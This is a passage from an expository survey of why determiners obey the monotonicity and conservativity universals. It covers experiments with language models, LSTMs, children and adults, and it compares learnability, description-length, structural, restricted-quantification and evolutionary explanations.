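A language model can also learn a meaning from examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights. Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, gave three open models 20 examples in each prompt. In one example, Alice might have 8 of 15 boxes and be described as having "the desired quantity". The model then had to decide whether Alice had the desired quantity in a new case. In a second version, the question included the meaning itself, for instance by asking whether Alice had more than half of the boxes.

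| Model | "More than half", from examples | "Less than half", from examples | "More than half", stated | "Less than half", stated |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| OLMo-2-13B | 77.2% | 41.8% | 84.2% | 77.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 90.6% | 44.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| K2-65B | 92.8% | 78.4% | 94.2% | 92.8% |

All three models learned the upward meaning much better than the downward one, but the gap shrank when the question stated the meaning. The models could therefore apply "less than half" but often failed to infer it. Results were similar for other fractions. Wang suggests that the models prefer simpler concepts and that a hidden negation makes downward meanings logically more complex.

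The wording of the prompt may be a better explanation. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50 per cent, because half the answers were "yes". Two models scored below that on "less than half", so they must have tended to answer "yes" when Alice had a large share, despite the examples. That is a reasonable way to interpret a "desired" quantity, since people usually want more of things. An invented word like "gleeb" would not suggest a large share.

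Even without this problem, the experiment would not test the monotonicity universal, because "more than half" and "less than half" both satisfy it. Its result does resemble the one for adults, who also did better with an upward meaning than with a downward one. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones may learn both meanings from 20 examples.

### Short descriptions as a rival explanation

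Perhaps languages favour monotone meanings because those meanings are simple, and ease of learning is only a consequence. Researchers can measure a meaning's simplicity by choosing a formal language and finding the length of the shortest formula that expresses it, called its minimal description length. "Every", for instance, can be written as A ⊆ B or A − B = ∅, and the first is shorter. An exploratory study by van de Pol, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, *Complexity and learnability in the explanation of semantic universals of quantifiers*, looked at how complexity relates to learning. In 2023 van de Pol and a larger team generated tens of thousands of quantifiers and found that, for each of the three properties, quantifiers with the property had shorter descriptions on average than those without it. The simplicity account therefore covers conservativity, which the network experiments did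 not.

There are exceptions to the average pattern. "Not all" and "not only" have equally short descriptions, but adults found "not only" far harder. The result also depended on the measure of complexity. When the team instead measured how far a quantifier's pattern of truth values could be compressed, monotone quantifiers were still simpler, but quantifiers that satisfied the other universals were often more complex.

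Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik compared the two explanations directly in *Cognitive Thermometers*. Their regression used data from the 2025 network experiments to predict each quantifier's degree of monotonicity from its ease of learning and description length. Ease of learning had a much stronger effect. Adding ease of learning to description length significantly improved the prediction, while the reverse improved it very little.

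This favours the learning account, but less than it might seem to. How hard a meaning is for a network to learn and how monotone it is both depend on the pattern of true and false answers across situations, while description length depends on the shortest formula that produces that pattern. We would therefore expect difficulty to be more closely related to monotonicity than to description length, whatever caused the universal. The regression also did not predict which meanings languages have words for, which is what both theories are meant to explain.

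The more fundamental objection to description length is that it depends on which symbols the formal language treats as basic. If "at least" and "at most" are basic, "exactly three" needs a longer formula than "at least three", because it combines "at least three" with "at most three". If "exactly" and "more than" are basic, "at least three" needs the longer formula, "exactly three or more than three".

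The choice of logical operators can greatly affect how long a formula a category needs. Four yes-or-no features allow 65,536 categories. With nine operators, a formula of at most eight symbols can express any of them, but with only "or" and "not", some need 35. Researchers also can't easily find out which operators people's minds use. In simulations by Carcassi and Szymanik, data on how people learn categories were enough to identify the right set of operators in well under one per cent of cases.

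### Is the order of difficulty the same for every learner?

*Cognitive Thermometers* presents machine learning as a way to avoid this arbitrary choice. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's invariance thesis is that the same meanings are easier or harder for all sufficiently general learners, even if some need more training than others, and that the universals follow this shared order of difficulty. Their main evidence is that largely the same quantifiers were easier for LSTMs and transformers, which work very differently.

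They compare the thesis to a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. According to the theorem, changing the programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the object. But the change can differ between objects, so two objects whose shortest programs are similar in length can swap ranks. Most determiners have short definitions, and the theorem does not determine their order. The analogy therefore gives the thesis little support.

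Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik concede that the thesis is false without restrictions, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner is better than every other on average across all possible things to learn. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for zero to seven black dogs and has to guess the answer for eight. For every meaning that makes its guess right, there is another that fits the same earlier answers and makes the guess wrong. A learner can do well on some meanings only by doing badly on others, and different learners can make different trade-offs. The thesis can therefore hold only for a limited range of meanings and learners. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik limit it to "sufficiently natural" meanings and to general learners that are plausible models of the mind, and they regard defining these limits as the central problem.

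How hard a quantifier is to learn also depends on how the objects are coded. In the 2019 experiments, "not all" and "not only" were equally hard because the codes treated the restrictor and scope alike. If the network had received only the dogs, each marked as black or not, it could have learned "not all dogs are black" but not "not only dogs are black", which depends on whether anything else is black. The order of difficulty would have changed even though the network and the two meanings stayed the same. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik object that Kolmogorov complexity can rank quantifiers differently depending on how they are written as strings of digits, but this objection applies equally to their own measure.

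People and networks sometimes differ in which meanings they learn more easily. "The last 3" was harder than "the first 3" for the LSTMs, but the adults learned the two equally well. "Not only" was much harder than "not all" for the adults, but not for the LSTMs. This may be because the adults knew English, or because the codes did not match the way people see a scene. Both explanations are reasonable, and they imply that what a learner already knows and how it represents a scene can change which meanings are easier to learn.

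Comparing "most" with "an even number of" would be a good test of the thesis. Transformers learn "most" much more easily, but evenness might be easier for a network that processes one object at a time, as the automata ranking would suggest. If LSTMs and transformers ranked the two meanings differently, defenders of the thesis could not exclude evenness just because no language seems to have a simple determiner for it, since the thesis is supposed to explain why languages lack such words. They would need another reason, and they would have to state it before comparing the learners.

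## Why determiners are conservative

Languages can express non-conservative relations. English does so with the adverb "only" and the verb "outnumber". The LSTMs in the 2019 experiments learned "not only" as fast as "not all". It is therefore puzzling that determiners never seem to express such relations.

Keenan and Stavi suggested that people build determiner meanings from basic ones, such as those of "every" and "some", and that these can only produce conservative meanings. Carcassi (2026), in *Compositionality and the lexicon in evolutionary semantics*, repeats the objection that this restates the fact that determiners are conservative without explaining it. Other explanations are easier to test. Non-conservative determiners may be hard to learn, grammar may disguise them, determiners may not relate two sets at all, or conservativity may make a language simpler as a whole.

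### Are non-conservative determiners harder to learn?

The ease-of-learning hypothesis predicts that learners will do better with a conservative meaning than with a non-conservative one of similar complexity.

*Conservativity and learnability of determiners* (Hunter and Lidz, 2013) tested this prediction with 20 children aged four and five. Each child saw cards showing boys and girls, some on a beach and some on the grass. An experimenter explained that a puppet liked a card "because gleeb girls are on the beach", or disliked it because that was not true. For half the children, "gleeb" meant "not all", so the puppet liked cards with a girl on the grass. For the others, it meant "not only", so the puppet liked cards with a boy on the beach. After five examples, the children sorted five new cards themselves.

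Spenader and de Villiers, who later repeated the experiment, report in *Are conservative quantifiers easier to learn?* that the children sorted an average of 4.1 cards correctly when "gleeb" meant "not all" and 3.1 when it meant "not only". Guessing would give 2.5. Half of the "not all" group got every card right, compared with one child in the other group. Even that child may have understood "gleeb" conservatively. The teaching slides *Lecture 2.2* quote a remark that the puppet was confused about which characters were boys and which were girls. If "girls" meant the boys, "gleeb" could have meant "some".

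The groups were small. If the two meanings were equally hard, a difference at least as large as five perfect scores to one would still occur about one time in seven.

Spenader and de Villiers (2019) did not replicate the difference. Children in two groups of ten sorted an average of 3.0 of the five cards correctly with "not all" and 3.4 with "not only". Among 18 adults, accuracy was 56 per cent with "not all" and 69 per cent with "not only", but the difference was not significant. Some of the successful adults said that they had just looked for boys on the beach. Others had decided that "gleeb" meant "non-", so that "gleeb girls" were boys. Neither set of adults had learned a determiner. Every card came with the same sentence, so they could sort the cards using a rule about the pictures.

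Spenader and de Villiers then tried a different method with Dutch children. A puppet judged sentences such as "flep pirates have a treasure chest", and made the false ones true by giving out toy chests or taking them away. The children learned "flep" almost perfectly when it meant "all" or "only", but only 5 of 18 succeeded when it meant "not all", and 4 of 19 when it meant "not only".

They conclude that ease of learning is not a plausible explanation of the universal. But an experiment can hardly show which meaning is easier when most children learn neither. The children's success with "only" is not a clear counterexample either, since they already knew the adverb and could have understood "flep" as another word for it.

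### Why the words "of the" matter

In "gleeb girls are on the beach", "gleeb" could be an adjective, as in "friendly girls", or an adverb, as in "only girls", instead of a determiner. The universal does not apply to adjectives or adverbs, so it would not make "gleeb" harder to learn for someone who chose either interpretation.

English speakers say "most of the circles are blue" but not "friendly of the circles are blue" or "only of the circles are blue". Learners can therefore tell from the sentence "gleeb of the circles are blue" that "gleeb" is a determiner.

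Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou used this sentence in three experiments with 60 adults each (*New evidence for the unlearnability of non-conservative quantifiers*, 2022). For half of the participants, it meant that all but one of the circles were blue. For the others, it meant that the circles outnumbered the blue things by one. Suppose a picture shows three circles, one of them blue, and a blue square. The sentence is false on the first meaning, because two circles are not blue, and true on the second, because there are three circles and two blue things.

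Participants saw 16 pictures, each with the sentence or its negation, and then judged six more. A caption gave the number of circles and the number of blue shapes, so people in the non-conservative group could have answered by comparing the two numbers. They did no better than chance, while the conservative group did significantly better.

The result was the same when the test sentences were about circles with stars instead of blue circles, so participants had not merely matched the new pictures to the old ones. In the third experiment, Knowlton and colleagues told participants the definition and used it to explain why the sentence was true or false of each of eight pictures. After a five-minute break, the non-conservative group still did not perform significantly better than chance.

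A fourth experiment used "gleeb" as a verb. One group read sentences like "the circles gleeb the blue circles" and the other read "the circles gleeb the blue shapes". Both groups beat chance, and their scores did not differ significantly. This shows that people can learn to make the comparison they had failed to learn when "gleeb" was a determiner. The similarity between the groups is less informative, because the verb meant "outnumber by one" in both. The verb task may also have been easier because its sentences mention "the blue shapes" as a group, whereas the determiner sentences only contain "are blue".

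The phrase "of the circles" has a disadvantage too, because it may draw attention to the circles and so favour any meaning that is about circles alone. Knowlton and colleagues reply that ordinary phrases such as "every circle" have the same effect. They add that this effect probably has the same cause as conservativity, so controlling for it may be futile.

Ramotowska's experiments with and without "of the" also suggested that the grammar of the sentence makes "not only" hard to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that "not only" was still learnable, because a few people passed the test with it. That is doubtful, since the 4 per cent who passed were about two people, and about one would be expected to pass by guessing.

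There is also evidence that the restrictor, not the scope, is the set that matters. Some linguists have proposed a weaker universal, on which every determiner ignores either what lies outside its restrictor or what lies outside its scope. "Only" would satisfy it if it were a determiner. *The strength of a universal* (Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou, 2024) found that adults could learn conservative determiners but not those that satisfied only the weaker condition.

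### Could experience explain the difficulty?

Adults have heard conservative determiners all their lives and probably no others. They might find a non-conservative one hard just because it is unfamiliar.

Mhasawade, Szabó and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Networks and Quantifier Conservativity*, looked for such an effect in LSTMs. They used ten meanings in mirror-image pairs, such as "all" and "only", or "most As are Bs" and "most Bs are As". The networks received 6,000 training examples of each of four meanings, but 750 each of "all" and "only". The mix of those four meanings varied across five experiments, from all conservative to all non-conservative.

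"All" did not become easier than "only" as the share of conservative meanings rose, so there was no sign that experience with conservative determiners had taught the networks to ignore things outside the restrictor. Average final accuracy was 91.2 per cent for both. The researchers compared the two at 61 points during training in each experiment and never found a significant difference, although their threshold was strict enough that they could have missed a small one.

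Mhasawade and colleagues infer that the children's preference was not only a product of the determiners they had heard. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it leaves open whether experience with grammar could produce the preference. A child can notice that the relevant set is always the one named by the noun next to the determiner. The networks in this experiment, like the 2019 networks, received coded objects and labels but no sentences, so they had no nouns or word order from which to learn that pattern.

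### The structural account: grammar hides the difference

On the structural account, determiners could have non-conservative meanings, but nobody would be able to tell. Danny Fox and Dominique Sportiche were among those who suggested the idea, and Romoli, in *A structural account of Conservativity*, developed it. It has three premises:

1. A quantified noun phrase moves silently to the edge of the sentence before interpretation.
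2. It leaves a copy of itself in its old position.
3. The copy means something like "the dog x", so the rest of the sentence can be true only of dogs.

The sentence "equi dogs are black" means that there are equal numbers of dogs and black things. It is true in a scene containing only five dogs, three of them black, and two black cats.

1. "Equi dogs" moves and leaves a copy: [equi dogs] [the dog x is black].
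2. The bracket on the right is true of the three black dogs. It is not true of the black cats, because "the dog x" cannot refer to a cat.
3. "Equi" therefore compares five dogs with three black dogs, and the sentence is false. Without the copy, it would have compared five dogs with five black things, and the sentence would have been true.

With finitely many dogs, the two numbers are equal only if all the dogs are black. "Equi dogs are black" therefore means the same as "every dog is black". In general, the determiner always receives A and A ∩ B instead of A and B:

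| Original relation | With A ∩ B in place of B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B have equally many members ("equi") | A and A ∩ B have equally many members | Same as "every" |
| A outnumbers B by one | A outnumbers A ∩ B by one | Same as "all but one" |
| B lies inside A ("only") | A ∩ B lies inside A | Always true |
| B does not lie inside A ("not only") | A ∩ B does not lie inside A | Always false |

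Romoli's *Toward a Structural Account of Conservativity* treats these outcomes differently. Determiners like "equi" may exist but are undetectable, so "every" might really mean "equi". The paper also assumes that languages exclude words that make every sentence containing them trivial, so determiners whose sentences would always be true or always be false do not occur.

The account covers complex determiners as well as single words, and it does not apply to verbs or adverbs, which agrees with the experiments on "gleeb". It depends heavily on movement being obligatory. A subject such as "equi dogs" can combine with "are black" without moving, as "most dogs" did in the earlier step-by-step computation. If speakers could interpret the subject without moving it, the non-conservative meaning would remain possible.

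The results with "outnumber by one" also do not quite fit the account. In the first of those experiments, "all but one" gave the opposite answer to "outnumber by one" for every test picture. Someone who had stored the non-conservative meaning, and whose grammar then converted it to "all but one", would have got nearly all the pictures wrong, but participants scored close to chance. This does not refute the account, because the training examples also contradicted the converted meaning, so learners may have abandoned it.

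### The restricted-quantification account: there is no second set

Other linguists think the noun limits what the sentence is about and the determiner specifies how many of those things meet a condition, so the determiner does not relate two sets. On this view, "every dog is black" means roughly "of the dogs, each one is black". This idea is older than the relational theory. A sixth-century commentary on Aristotle explained "every man is an animal" as meaning that "animal" holds of every individual that falls under "man".

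If determiners work this way, conservativity needs no separate explanation. Black cats cannot affect the truth of a sentence evaluated only over dogs. "Equi" is impossible because it depends on the total number of black things, which cannot be determined from the dogs alone.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that the relational theory treats restriction as a property determiners merely happen to have. Westerståhl's *Explaining Quantifier Restriction* replies to this objection. Mathematically, restricted quantifiers are the familiar relativised quantifiers, so the disagreement is about how to explain the restriction.

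Knowlton, Pietroski and colleagues (2023), in *Psycholinguistic evidence for restricted quantification*, turned the disagreement into an experiment. They assumed that people tend to check a sentence by working out the things its meaning explicitly mentions. People who have thought of some objects as a group can usually estimate how many there were. The accounts therefore make different predictions about what people will remember after checking "every big circle is blue":

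| Account | Number of big circles | Number of blue circles | Number of big blue circles |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Relation between A and B | remembered | remembered | not remembered |
| Structural account, relation between A and A ∩ B | remembered | not necessarily | remembered |
| Restricted quantification | remembered | not remembered | not remembered |

Participants read a sentence, saw up to 48 circles of three sizes and three colours for one second, and judged whether the sentence was true. They then said how many big, blue or big blue circles there had been. A separate task measured how well they could estimate each number when they knew what to look for, by showing them the question before the picture.

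After checking the sentence, people estimated the number of big circles as well as they had in the separate task, but they were significantly worse at estimating the number of blue circles and of big blue circles. The poor estimates for big blue circles are surprising because half of the sentences were true. In those cases all the big circles were blue, so there were as many big blue circles as big circles, but people did not use one number to work out the other.

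Knowlton and colleagues found the same pattern with "all big circles are blue", "every circle that is big is blue" and "every big one is a blue one". The last two sentences describe size and colour in similar grammatical forms, so the difference between a noun phrase and a verb phrase is unlikely to explain the pattern. The evidence about big blue circles was weaker for "every circle that is big is blue", where two statistical measures disagreed. In a fifth experiment, participants could press a button marked "I don't know!". When asked about blue or big blue circles, they pressed it more often than in the separate task. Each experiment had 48 participants after exclusions.

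This is good evidence that people checking "every" treat the restrictor and the scope differently, but it is less clear that the difference comes from the word's meaning. To check whether one set lies inside another, a person can go through the members of the smaller set and stop at the first exception. They would then have no impression of the larger set's size, even if "every" expresses a relation between the two sets. Knowlton and colleagues argue that people would have no reason to avoid grouping the blue circles, because earlier experiments showed that people can keep track of three groups at once without extra difficulty. But people also have no reason to group them if the task does not require it.

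Determiners with the same truth conditions also produce different results. In an earlier experiment, Knowlton, Pietroski and colleagues found that people estimated the size of the restrictor better after sentences with "every" or "all" than after sentences with "each". They conclude that "each" leads people to think of individuals, not a group. A determiner can therefore be conservative without leading people to treat even its restrictor as a set.

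The memory experiments cover only "every" and "all". "Most dogs are black" requires some record of how many dogs are black, so any account probably involves two groups. On the restricted account, people select the dogs first and then the black ones among them. On the relational account, they select the dogs and the black things separately and then find the overlap. Knowlton and colleagues leave it to later work to find evidence that distinguishes these procedures.

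### How conservativity could make a language simpler

Even if speakers understand determiners as restricted quantifiers, that leaves open why languages came to work that way. Carcassi offers an evolutionary explanation in which conservativity is a property of the rule that combines a determiner with its two sets.

The standard definitions of "every", "some" and "no" can all mention A ∩ B. A language can avoid this repetition by putting A ∩ B into the combining rule once:

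Q(A, B) becomes Q(A, A ∩ B)

Each determiner then needs only a short definition, so the rule shortens the total description more in a language with more determiners. "Every" requires its two sets to have the same size, "some" requires the second set to have a member, and "no" requires it to be empty. This definition of "every" is the same as that of "equi", but the rule turns it into the usual meaning of "every".

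Carcassi tested whether this saving is worthwhile in a simulated language with three determiners. A speaker and a listener see five numbered objects, but only the speaker knows which ones are targets. The speaker chooses the most informative sentence available, and the listener rules out possibilities, including those that a stronger sentence would have described. A computer search generated many combinations of determiners and combining rules to find optimal languages, meaning those for which no other language was both simpler and better for communication.

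The simplest optimal languages had at least one useless determiner and communicated badly. Those of intermediate complexity communicated much better for a small increase in complexity, and all of them were conservative. One had words for "all", "none" and "at least two". The most complex optimal languages communicated only slightly better than the intermediate ones, and they were not conservative because their determiners depended on the size of the whole domain.

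Conservativity helped because it created useful entailments between sentences. If there are at least two dogs, "all dogs are targets" entails "at least two dogs are targets". The weaker sentence can therefore carry a scalar implicature that the stronger one is false. When Carcassi removed these inferences, the optimal languages included both conservative and non-conservative ones. When he fixed the combining rule so that it could not include A ∩ B, most optimal languages were non-conservative.

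The model may also explain why English speakers can learn "outnumber" but not a determiner with a similar meaning. The rule gives any new determiner A and A ∩ B as its inputs. It does not apply to verbs, few of which relate sets anyway.

The simulation is small, and its results could depend on the basic operations from which Carcassi built the meanings. He also assumed that the combining rule deals with the noun before the predicate. Without that assumption, one more language was optimal, and it contained "equi". The model does not explain why the noun rather than the predicate supplies the restriction. It shows which languages strike a good balance, but does not simulate how a community would arrive at such a language.

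Under the evolutionary account, conservativity comes from a rule that English speakers have learned, so adults' failure with "gleeb" is partly a fact about English. Someone who learned a complete set of invented determiners that all ignored things outside the scope, rather than things outside the restrictor, might adopt a different rule. Under the structural and restricted accounts, no amount of such training should work. Experiments that add a single new determiner to English cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

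### Composing without a set for the scope

All these accounts agree about when "every dog is black" is true, so a relation between two sets still correctly describes its truth conditions. But if the restricted account is right, speakers select the dogs and check whether each one is black without ever collecting the black things, so they do not compute that relation.

The same applies to a neural network. The test scene has five dogs, three of them black, and nine cats, four of them black. A network could evaluate "every dog is black" by finding the dogs and looking for one that is not black. It would never form the set of seven black animals, but its answer would still depend on the determiner, the noun and the adjective in the right way. For "most", it would also have to compare the number of black dogs with the number of non-black dogs. The quantification memory network has roughly this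 design.

Failing to find a representation of all the black animals inside a model therefore does not show that the model fails to compose. Similarly, swapping the model's internal representations of "dogs" and "black animals" makes sense as an experiment only if the model stores both in the same form. If it treats "black" as a condition to check, a better intervention is to replace that condition with "white". In this scene, that should change the answer to "most dogs are black" from "true" to "false", because at most two of the dogs can be white.

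Tests based only on answers don't need to change. The black cats are still useful, because a model that wrongly counts them will make mistakes whether it represents the scope as a set or as a condition. A model that collected all the black animals and then picked out the dogs would also be composing correctly, even if people do it differently.
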